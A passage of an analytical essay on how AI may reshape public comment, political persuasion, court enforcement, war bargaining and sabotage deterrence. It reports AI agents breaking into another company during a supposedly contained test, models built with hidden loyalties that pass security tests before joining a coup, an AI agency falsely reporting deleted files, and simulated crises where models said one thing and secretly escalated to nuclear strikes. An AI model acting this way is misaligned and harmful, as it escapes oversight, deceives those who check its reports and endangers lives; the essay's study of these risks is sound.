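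Schneier and Sanders expect any advantage one side gains to be temporary, which is plausible because both sides can buy similar tools. But a temporary advantage can have lasting effects. If an industry floods an agency with excellent comments a year before the agency has software to sort them, the rule the agency adopts that year may stay in force for decades.

There are few measurements of these contests. In 2017, broadband companies arranged for millions of fraudulent comments to the Federal Communications Commission opposing internet regulation, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour of it. Both used software that is primitive by today's standards. By one 2025 estimate, people were using AI to help write a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. These figures don't measure whether the comments changed a rule. An agency is not supposed to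 count comments like votes, so a million copies of one argument should carry no more weight than one. Officials would have a more serious problem if they received a million different arguments, because they would have to consider them all.

Schneier and Sanders describe one harm in which officials use AI to dismiss the public instead of listening to it. This could happen even if both sides had equally capable AI. Suppose an agency uses AI to sort 10,000 comments on a hospital rule into six themes, and the summary leaves out a comment from a night nurse who noticed that the rule requires a signature from someone who works only during the day. The summary would look balanced, but the agency would make a mistake that the comment process exists to prevent. If the agency published the summary before making its decision, the nurse could at least object.

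### Political persuasion

In an election, campaigns compete and voters judge them. The risk from AI depends on how voters encounter it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's views when told to argue for a side, but their ordinary informative answers had no detectable effect.

AI is also more persuasive in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message by the same model. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites experiments in which AI moved attitudes by 10 points or more, and reports that AI conversations can change what people do.

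A campaign's AI can only persuade voters who are willing to talk to it. Suppose a campaign gets 10% of voters to talk to its AI, and each moves 10 points toward its candidate. Average opinion then shifts by 1 point. If the rival campaign does the same with a different 10%, the two shifts cancel out. If the rival reaches only 5%, the first campaign has a net gain of half a point. If both sides have equally good AI, the advantage therefore goes to the campaign that can get more people to talk to it, which still depends on money, volunteers and enthusiasm.

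Effects in real campaigns would probably be smaller. People in an experiment have agreed to take part, while the voters who choose to talk to a party's chatbot may mostly support that party already. Opinions about a policy are also probably easier to change than votes. Research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that campaign advertisements changed vote choice by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect of a chatbot conversation also fades, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that only 36% to 42% of it was left after a month. Chatbots would therefore be most valuable in the last days of a campaign, when the other side has the least time to reply.

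Covert persuasion is more troubling in principle, because a rival cannot answer an argument it doesn't know about. It would also be available mainly to companies that run popular chatbots, so the campaigns could not match each other. Ordinary informative answers had no detectable effect, but a company could make its chatbot slant them. If half of all voters used the same chatbot and it moved their votes by one point, the company behind it could shift the result by half a point, enough to decide a very close election.

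*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that teaching people a little about AI makes them harder to sway.

### What makes a contest resilient

These cases are too few to establish general rules, but they differ in ways that plausibly explain which of them are coping.

| Contest | How the judge or defender can check a claim | Slowest human step | Can a mistake be put right? |
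|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Run the code | Confirming flaws and installing patches | Partly, since a patch does not recover stolen data |
| Reports to curl | Test the bug, then judge whether it matters | Judging whether it matters | Yes, usually |
| Public comment | Mostly by judgement | Considering each new argument | Slowly, by a new rule or a lawsuit |
| Elections | Voters rarely check | Getting voters to listen | At the next election |

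Objective tests seem to help most. An engineer can run an attack reported by an AI and see whether it works, however clever the AI is. Work piles up when people have to make a judgement instead, as when curl's team decides whether a bug is a security risk.

Defenders also benefit when they can move first. Mozilla can search Firefox for flaws before releasing a new version, but an agency cannot answer a comment before receiving it. Defenders also need enough people to handle the work, and the freedom to change the rules when there are too few. Stenberg's team changed its procedure within days. Courts can rarely do that, and they cannot hand minor cases to volunteers.

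Elections have a different protection because voters have limited hours of attention, and AI cannot add to them. This protection would disappear if people came to rely on one AI for most of their political information, because that AI would already have their attention.

By these standards, a dispute over a damages calculation resembles software security, at least when the parties can narrow it to a figure a judge can check, while a dispute over "good faith" resembles public comment. Tax law falls in between, since a government can search a bill for loopholes before passing it but needs new legislation to fix the ones it missed.

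### From today's AI to superhuman AI

These results may not hold for much more capable systems. The contests so far have mostly been between people using AI of similar quality, and in Glasswing the defenders got early access to an unusually strong model, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an attacker has far better AI than the defender.

Attackers have also mostly stuck to familiar targets and flaws that were already public, so installing patches promptly could have stopped many of their attacks. A superhuman attacker might find kinds of flaws that no human has thought of, and old precautions would help less against those. Defenders with an equally good AI could look for the same flaws, but people would still have to test and install the patches. If defenders let AI do this work too, they would have to trust its judgement, as a court would have to trust an AI judge.

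Not every attacker will be a person who can be deterred or arrested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test that was supposed to be contained. Carrier Management reports that the break-in took the agents hours and would probably have taken a human weeks.

The record is also short, and it probably misses some successful attacks. Garrity notes that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public, so the figures for 2026 will rise.

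Some of these limits could make the evidence too pessimistic. Much of today's backlog of flaws is in old code that people wrote without AI. A superhuman programmer might write new code with very few flaws, so software could become much safer. It is harder to see how AI could do the same for a jury or an electorate, because people's weaknesses can't be patched the way software can.

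## Whether court rulings would still be obeyed

A court ruling has no effect until people carry it out, unlike a software patch, which works whether or not the attacker accepts it. Officials and banks can make a private party pay when it loses a case, but no higher authority can make a government comply. Yet governments with large armies regularly release prisoners, refund taxes and abandon policies because a few judges ordered them to.

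### Why governments obey courts

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, attributes this restraint to coordination among citizens. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups to stay in power. If both groups would resist a violation of anyone's rights, he doesn't attempt one because he would lose power. If only one group resists, it suffers for resisting and he stays in power.

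The ruler's best tactic is to buy off one group. Suppose a government seizes a dockworkers' strike fund and gives half to farmers. The farmers gain now, so they will resist only if they expect to be the next victims and think the dockworkers would then help them. Weingast concludes that limits on a government last only if officials see respecting them as in their own interest. He applies this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when rival factions joined to remove James II and then wrote down what a king must not do.

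People also have to agree on what counts as a violation. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models a seller and two buyers. Only a boycott by both buyers hurts the seller enough to deter cheating, but each buyer has her own idea of what counts as cheating. An institution that publicly classifies conduct as right or wrong can solve this problem even if it can't punish anyone. Each buyer joins a boycott over the other's grievance because staying out would show that boycotts no longer work, and the seller could then cheat her too. This only works if the classification is general, stable, impersonal and open to new arguments.

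When a court rules against the government, police officers, clerks and voters can all learn that the government has acted illegally, and each knows that the others have learned it too. If AI led to rulings whose reasons nobody can follow, or to rules that change every few days, people would find it harder to agree that the government has broken the law.

People also obey for reasons other than fear of resistance. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, cite evidence that people comply more readily with legal rules they believe treat them fairly. They describe the rule of law as an equilibrium in which institutions, beliefs and behaviour sustain one another. A country could therefore keep its courts and constitution but lose the behaviour that made them effective.

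### A president and five groups

Suppose a court orders a president to release a newspaper editor. If he refuses, the police, soldiers, clerks, taxpayers and other workers each decide whether to keep cooperating with him. He has to back down if at least three of the five groups stop. A group that stops alone is punished and achieves nothing, so each group's decision depends on what it expects the others to do.

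The president would lose three times as much by being forced to back down as he would gain by keeping the editor in prison. He therefore defies the court only if the chance of being stopped is below 25%. The table gives that chance, assuming that the groups decide independently and that AI loyal to the president does the work of any group it replaces.

| Groups still made up of people | Each is 30% likely to refuse | Each is 60% likely to refuse | Each is 90% likely to refuse |
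|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 68% | 99% |
| 4 | 8% | 48% | 95% |
| 3 | 3% | 22% | 73% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose each group is 30% likely to refuse without a ruling. The president then has only a 16% chance of being stopped, so the editor stays in prison. If a clear ruling makes each group 60% likely to refuse, that chance rises to 68% and the president releases the editor, even though the judges have no force of their own.

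If AI then replaces the soldiers and clerks, the three remaining groups can stop the president only if they all refuse. The chance of that is 22%, so he ignores the ruling. If each group is instead 90% likely to refuse, he still obeys the ruling after those replacements, but replacing one more group leaves nobody able to stop him. A country with strong habits of resistance might therefore see little change in its courts until shortly before they lost their power over the government.

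The figures are invented. Real groups watch one another, so refusals are likely to spread or die out together. The number of groups needed would also vary, because a few hundred soldiers in the capital may matter more than a million taxpayers.

### People who can refuse

Enforcing a court order can depend on armed guards choosing not to obstruct it, as it did in South Korea. After President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly declared martial law in December 2024, a court approved a warrant to detain him. His guards blocked investigators on 3 January 2025, but put up little resistance when the investigators returned twelve days later.

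Most refusals are less dramatic. A clerk can ask for an order in writing, and a police officer can be slow to find someone. Jan Kulveit and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even collecting taxes and keeping order depend on widespread voluntary compliance. They add that a government cannot do too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers could overthrow it or let others do so.

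Needing people also gives a ruler a reason to accept limits. Soldiers, officials and lenders are more willing to support him if a court or parliament can hold him to his promises. A ruler who can replace them has less need to reassure them.

### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

The argument that AI would weaken obedience has four premises.

1. Governments obey courts largely because defiance could cost them cooperation they need.
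2. AI could do the work of the people who might refuse.
3. AI workers would follow orders even when a court had forbidden them.
4. The people giving those orders would be the ones who wanted to defy the court.

Weingast's theory makes the claim about cooperation plausible, but nobody has measured how much cooperation matters compared with habit and conviction. If officials obey mainly because they believe they should, courts would keep some of their power as long as people with that belief held office.

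AI is likely to replace some government workers sooner than others. Clerks, analysts and tax inspectors do most of their work on computers, which AI agents can already use. Replacing police officers and soldiers would also require capable robots, although drones and automated surveillance could let a much smaller force control the same population.

Whether AI workers would follow unlawful orders depends on how people build them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and not designed to obey the law. A henchman would have no prison sentence to fear, so its main reason to respect the law would be to keep its boss out of legal trouble, and it might do that equally well by hiding the evidence.

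They give the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight. To punish him for being rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner suffers permanent damage. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. In a state with strong legal immunity, he could not sue the state either. The pharmacy staff would not be liable, because the forged note deceived them, so a court could have nobody to rule against.

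The premise about who gives the orders is the least certain. One office could control government AI, or agencies, regional governments and courts could share control. A small group could also try to take control by force or deception.

### A sudden seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how such a group, or even one person, might take over an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Or the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its products. Military robots with such loyalties might pass every security test, then join a coup after the army had deployed them. A few people with exclusive use of AI that has superhuman skill in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design might also gradually gain enough power to stage a coup.

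Davidson and his co-authors note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. An army might therefore become dangerous long before AI replaced most of its soldiers.

They recommend that AI developers prohibit their systems from helping with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

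These safeguards depend on different people. A president planning a coup would not enforce limits on himself, and an audit may miss a well-hidden loyalty. Using several suppliers seems more robust, because a plotter inside one company would control only part of the government's AI, but it would help less against a president who could order every supplier to make its systems obey him.

### A slow loss of influence

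People could also lose control of their government without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments could stop depending on their citizens through a series of steps that each seem sensible. AI officials would be cheaper and faster than human ones, and would not take bribes or build rival centres of power. A government that refused to use them might fall behind other states.

Taxes show how this could happen. If people provide 80% of a government's revenue and a quarter of them refuse to pay, it loses 20% of its income. If AI companies provide most of the revenue and people only 10%, the same protest costs it 2.5%. The taxpayers in the earlier example would lose their influence even though no AI had replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them.

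Elections and courts could continue. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly rely on AI to write them and even to explain existing law. Police AI could predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. The government might never defy a ruling, because it could lawfully change the rules until courts had little to enforce against it, and soldiers and clerks would never receive an order that they clearly should refuse.

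*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) challenges part of this argument, observing that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change objectives and take authority back. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect the loss of influence, but much less reason to think it could never be reversed.

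*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. They could ban it from critical sectors, limit how large AI-run companies may grow until they have proved trustworthy, or require developers to vary their training methods so that AI systems don't all share the same goals. This is a good answer while votes still have force, but a weaker one later, because the worry is that governments will need voters less. Kolt also warns against assuming that the legal system will adapt by itself. He mentions an old prediction, which has not come true, that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe.

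*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that these gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption, whether from regulation, war or economic trouble, would keep governments dependent on people for longer and give voters more time to act.

The comparison with oil states is also imperfect, since Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Retired people in many democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. But retired people live among workers and soldiers who expect to retire themselves, so their example does not show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

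### Many hands and better-informed citizens

Power is also spread across more than five groups. Data centres need electricity, replacement parts and technicians. Regional governments may control their own police, and foreign companies may supply the chips. A president would have to replace or win over many people before he could safely ignore a court. This makes a sudden takeover difficult in the near future, but it offers less protection if AI gradually takes over the work of running power plants and making repairs too.

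AI could also help people resist. Citizens could use it to search public spending records, compare officials' statements with their actions, or summarize a 200-page judgment in a paragraph. Clerks could use it to find out confidentially whether enough of their colleagues would refuse an order. Suppose AI replaced two of the groups in the example but raised the other three groups' chances of refusing from 60% to 90% each. The chance of stopping the president would then be 73%, up from 68%.

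The government could use similar tools to identify the clerks who had agreed to refuse, and dismiss them before they did. Which effect is larger depends on who has the better AI and whether people can communicate without the government reading their messages. Citizens have an advantage where they can use independent models and a free press, but courts in those countries are already the safest.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

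O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the ability to refuse into the AI itself. A law-following AI would reject its user's illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. If the AI soldiers and clerks in the example were built this way, the president would again face five groups that might refuse.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law treats employees and other agents as having their own duty to obey it, so that employers cannot profit from harm done on their behalf. AI agents have no such duty now. O'Keefe and colleagues propose creating one and barring the government from using AI in sensitive roles unless someone has shown that it follows the law rigorously. Courts could also cancel decisions made by AI agents that serve their users even when that means breaking the law, and manufacturers could design chips to run only certified agents.

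*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought ordinary liability could keep private companies' AI in check. Few disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials. The case for refusal by design is therefore strongest in government.

Too much caution would also have drawbacks. A military AI that wrongly refused to fire at a lawful target could get soldiers on its own side killed. Automatic compliance could also make rules stricter in practice than legislators intended.

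Some abuses would not break any law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate when AI acts with superhuman speed or on a huge scale. A police officer may legally watch one person in a public street, for example, but a million AI agents watching everyone could make protest almost impossible. A law-following AI would help with that surveillance unless the law changed.

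### Who decides what is lawful?

Suppose the president says an emergency law lets him imprison an editor, and a court says it doesn't. An AI guard that follows the law has to decide which of them is right.

An AI system that accepts the president's reading of the law provides no protection against him. This is a practical problem in the United States, where the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring AI to reject some of those interpretations would intrude on that power.

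If the AI guard relies on its own reading of the law, it might act on a conclusion that almost no human lawyer would accept. Even choosing a method of interpretation is controversial. Someone would have to decide in advance whether the AI should follow a law's exact words or its purpose, and every copy of the AI would apply that choice.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the AI predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or getting a presidential pardon. But many legal limits on a government never come before a court, so the AI may have little to base a prediction on.

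If AI soldiers followed court rulings, judges would also gain a power they have never had, because a single ruling could change how every AI soldier behaves. To reduce this danger, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of three judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law that governs these systems. Even so, a government would have far more reason to threaten judges or pack the courts with supporters. A superhuman advocate who could mislead a panel could win a ruling that changes how all these systems behave.

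Human officials spread this risk because each makes up their own mind, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake. In the example with five groups that are each 90% likely to refuse, the president is stopped 99% of the time if they decide independently. If one model with the same 90% chance of refusing does all five jobs, he is stopped only 90% of the time. More importantly, anyone who could secretly retrain that model could remove all five refusals at once.

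A sensible compromise might require AI agents to obey final court orders against the government, refuse to commit flagrant crimes even before a court has ruled, and refer doubtful cases to people. The agents should come from several developers, and no single official should be able to retrain them. These measures would make a coup considerably harder, but they would do much less to stop people from slowly losing influence, because AI that follows the law would also follow laws that reduced people's power.

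### When a court keeps its hearings but loses its force

A government that could ignore its courts might still keep them open. Businesses need someone to settle their disputes, and public trials make a government look lawful. For example, a car dealer who won a case against a manufacturer could still collect the money, while an editor who won his case against the government stayed in prison.

A government would become likely to defy court rulings if it could run its police, army and civil service with AI that obeyed it regardless of the courts, and if people had no other way to pressure it to comply. They might have no other way because the government no longer needed their taxes and work, because surveillance prevented them from organising, or because they could not find out that it had ignored a ruling. Elections would remain a check only if the government still had to leave office when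 it lost.

No government today has replaced enough people with AI to be able to ignore its courts. Over the next decade, defiance of some rulings is more plausible than a general refusal to obey. It would probably begin in areas such as secret surveillance or decisions about who may cross a border, where AI did most of the work and few outsiders could see the results. A court might order an agency to delete its files on a journalist, and the agency might falsely report that it had. If no human employee had seen the files, nobody could reveal that they still existed.

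A large AI company could escape the courts in a similar way if the government depended on its systems. Officials might hesitate to enforce a judgment against a company that could shut down the tax office. They would be more likely to enforce it if a second supplier were ready to take over.

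## War and the bargains that avoid it

Two states in a dispute have no common court that can force either to comply, so they must reach an agreement themselves or fight. Fighting kills people and destroys wealth the states could have divided, and both sides know this beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why even sensible leaders sometimes fail to agree. The lack of a world government to stop them from fighting doesn't explain why they would choose a war that leaves both worse off than a deal.

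### The bargaining range

Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory. A would win a war 60% of the time, and war would cost each side the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 60% − 10% = 50% of the territory to A, and 40% − 10% = 30% to B. These are their disagreement points, meaning what each party gets if bargaining fails. Any deal that gives A between 50% and 70% of the territory is better than war for both. In general, if A's chance of winning is p and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂, both prefer a deal to war when:

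p − c₁ < A's share < p + c₂

The range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war combined, so more destructive wars leave more room for agreement. Fearon's result assumes that neither leader enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide what they are disputing.

Lawsuits settle for the same reason. The car dealer with the 4-to-1 case and equal legal costs would accept anything above $640,000, and the manufacturer would pay up to $960,000 to avoid a trial. But states have no equivalent of discovery and no court to enforce a settlement.

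Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon doubted that this difficulty explains many wars, because states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Lotteries are another way to allocate such prizes, and Mafia bosses have used them to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really cases where the sides cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

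### Hidden information

Each side knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose war would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of the territory. If A thinks it would win 70% of the time and B thinks A would win only 40%, A will insist on at least 60% of the territory and B will offer at most 50%. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears whenever A's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than B's estimate of A's chance.

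The sides could avoid such a war by telling each other the truth, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. A state can make its threats more believable by doing something it would be unlikely to do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising its army, but this may start the war it was trying to avoid.

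Sometimes a state cannot reveal its strength without losing it. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region. Japan might have persuaded Russia to compromise by explaining how it planned to win, but that would also have helped Russia prepare.

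### Commitment problems

In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a bargain to war, but the bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This can cause a war even if both sides agree on all the facts.

Suppose A and B are competing for an income of 1 a year. B would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but A is about to become much stronger, and from next year B's chance would be only 10%. War permanently costs each side a tenth of the yearly income. Both sides value next year's income at 90% of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

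If B fights now, it can expect (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4. If it waits, fighting will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 a year, so B will gain nothing by resisting and A will be able to take everything. A can offer at most all of this year's income, which is worth 1. B therefore attacks.

A could promise B 45% of the income every year. That would be worth 4.5 to B and 5.5 to A, while war is worth only 4 to each. But once A became stronger, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and B knows this. As Fearon points out, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future invasion.

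The speed of the change matters more than its size. If B's chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year for eight years, it would still end up at 10%, but A could keep the peace by giving B 85% of the income in the first year, 80% in the second and so on, down to 50% in the eighth and nothing after that. Each payment is just enough to make B wait another year. When the chances are even, A can't buy B off in this way if B's chance is about to fall by more than about seven points in a single year.

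Fearon applied this reasoning to Germany, whose leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army. Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubted that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to risk war.

An advantage from striking first creates another commitment problem. If attacking first raised either side's chance of winning the territorial dispute by ten points, A would need at least 60% of the territory to refrain from attacking, and B would accept giving up at most 60%. Any larger advantage would leave no deal that both sides had reason to keep. Fearon thought such advantages usually worsen other causes of war by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, rather than starting wars on their own.

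### What AI could change

AI could make hidden information less of a problem. If both sides had systems that analysed satellite images, weapons purchases and past battles, they might agree more closely on who would win a war. AI could also check whether states were keeping their promises. A jointly built AI inspector could search a secret weapons site, report only whether it had found a forbidden weapon, and then delete everything else it had seen. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, which would be difficult if one had much better AI and might have tampered with the inspector.

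Inspection helps only if the other side can still respond when it discovers a violation. In the yearly income example, B gains nothing from learning next year that A has broken its promise, because by then B has only a 10% chance of winning.

A rising power could also share some of its new strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains of their own. A country with a lead in AI might similarly give a rival access to its models or chips. Domestic support for this would be hard to win, but sharing would reduce the shift in power that causes the problem.

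AI could also make bargaining harder. A rival can count tanks and ships from the air, but it cannot see how good a targeting program is. A state that demonstrated a new cyberweapon would show its victim what to repair, much as Japan would have helped Russia by revealing its war plans. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "fog of war machine" that would use AI to hide a state's intentions and abilities behind elaborate deceptions.

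Better intelligence can also be destabilising. Nuclear-armed submarines help keep the peace because an attacker cannot find and destroy them all before they retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and locate mobile missile launchers too. Each side would know more about the other but also have more reason to strike first.

Faster decisions are another danger. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 43 hours. Leaders would have no time for such discussions if automated weapons fired back within seconds. Payne also cites experimental research suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control over them. But people would then have less chance to stop the system after a false alarm.

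Fast shifts in power seem the most serious of these problems, because better information cannot solve them. If AI progress gave one state a large military advantage within a year, its rival might have a reason to attack even if both states knew exactly what was happening. If the advantage grew over a decade or spread quickly to other states, the two rivals would have a much better chance of negotiating.

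### How attack and defence change with investment

The offence–defence balance compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of defending successfully. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1.

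Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. An army can go round a wall that covers half a border, but a wall along the whole border may stop an invasion. Doubling the defender's spending on the wall can therefore much more than double its value.

Their model of software attacks shows the same effect. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find x of them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average, there are x × (10 − x) / 10 of these.

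| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps along the front that an attacker can exploit by concentrating its troops. When both armies are large, the defender can fill the gaps, and the attacker can fit only so many troops in one place.

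Missile defence is probably an exception. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and hits it 80% of the time, about two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and about 20 in an attack of 100. More interceptors per missile would help, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever launch enough to stop every missile, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can coordinate, hover near the target they protect and deal with several attackers in turn.

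This matters for AI because copying software or mass-producing cheap drones lets both sides increase their effort quickly. The rise in exploited software flaws during 2026 fits the early part of the pattern, but nobody knows how close software is to the point where defenders start to gain. The software model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If both sides' AI tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders benefit sooner.

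### Does a world of many powers need affordable defence?

If many powers have advanced AI and nobody rules over them, each has to be able to protect itself. A peaceful state can tolerate an aggressive neighbour if it can afford to defend itself. But if attack costs far less than defence, the peaceful state may have to strike first, spend heavily on weapons, or accept the protection of a stronger power. In that case, a world of many powers would tend to end in war or in domination by one of them.

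The risk of a devastating attack grows with the number of powers that could launch one. If two states each have a 1% chance of launching such an attack in a given year, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of them will. With 100 independent groups that each have the same 1% chance, the risk rises to 63%.

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, yet the threat of retaliation has kept nuclear states from all-out war with one another. But retaliation only deters an attacker whom the victim can identify and hurt, so it would be much less useful against an anonymous group or an AI system with copies hidden all over the world.

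A larger advantage for attackers may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires large armies and any wars are also large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. This is little reassurance if a short war could kill most of the population.

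Fearon also notes that some offensive weapons make total defeat more likely for both sides, which could make cautious leaders less willing to fight. Critics of the whole approach say nobody can define or measure the balance between attack and defence well, though Glaser and Kaufmann disagree. Garfinkel and Dafoe take no position on whether cheaper attack leads to more wars. The case for affordable defence is strongest if AI lets many small groups do great harm. A few large states that can all retaliate might not need it.

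### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way for states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence. A state that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to threaten sabotage before the project succeeds. The rivals could secretly interfere with a new model's training, launch cyberattacks on the data centres, or bomb them.

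"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers already deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, because each could sabotage a rival's project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

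In Fearon's terms, sabotage is an attempt to prevent the sudden shift in power that causes a commitment problem. It could be far less destructive than the war it is meant to avoid. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is a precedent.

The threat of sabotage works only if the rival is likely to notice the project in time. Suppose a state would gain 10 if a secret project succeeded and lose 5 if a rival discovered and sabotaged it. The state would go ahead unless the chance of sabotage was above two-thirds. If success were worth 100, that chance would have to be above 95% to deter it. So the larger the advantage superintelligence offers, the more likely sabotage has to be for the threat to work.

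*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that the proposal has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that neither side would want to change on its own, and that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves through many small steps, and states may disagree about which one justifies an attack. Bombing a data centre also does not destroy its engineers' knowledge or copies of the model stored elsewhere.

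In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. This is a good reason to expect threats of sabotage, but it doesn't show that the threats would be stable. A state that expected sabotage might hide its project more carefully or prepare to retaliate. The proposal seems most workable if superintelligence requires enormous data centres that are easy to find, and least workable if a better algorithm means a small, hidden one is enough.

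### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Then each chose a public statement of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

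*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports that AI models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all of their 21 games. In about three-quarters of the games, the rivals threatened to use strategic nuclear weapons. Massive attacks on cities were much rarer, with one deliberate case and a couple of accidental ones. When one model used a battlefield nuclear weapon, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

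Some of the play resembled Fearon's hidden-information problem. In games without a deadline, Claude mostly kept its word while the stakes were low, then took more aggressive actions than it had announced once the conflict grew. GPT-5.2 was restrained in those games and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it won 75%, sometimes with a sudden nuclear attack that its opponent had not predicted. Earlier good behaviour was therefore a poor guide to what either model would do later.

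These results do not show that AI would start a real nuclear war. The models played only a small number of games, which had a winner and nothing real at stake. The models are also older than the best ones available now. Payne says that such simulations are useful only if researchers compare them with how people reason. An earlier study he cites compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

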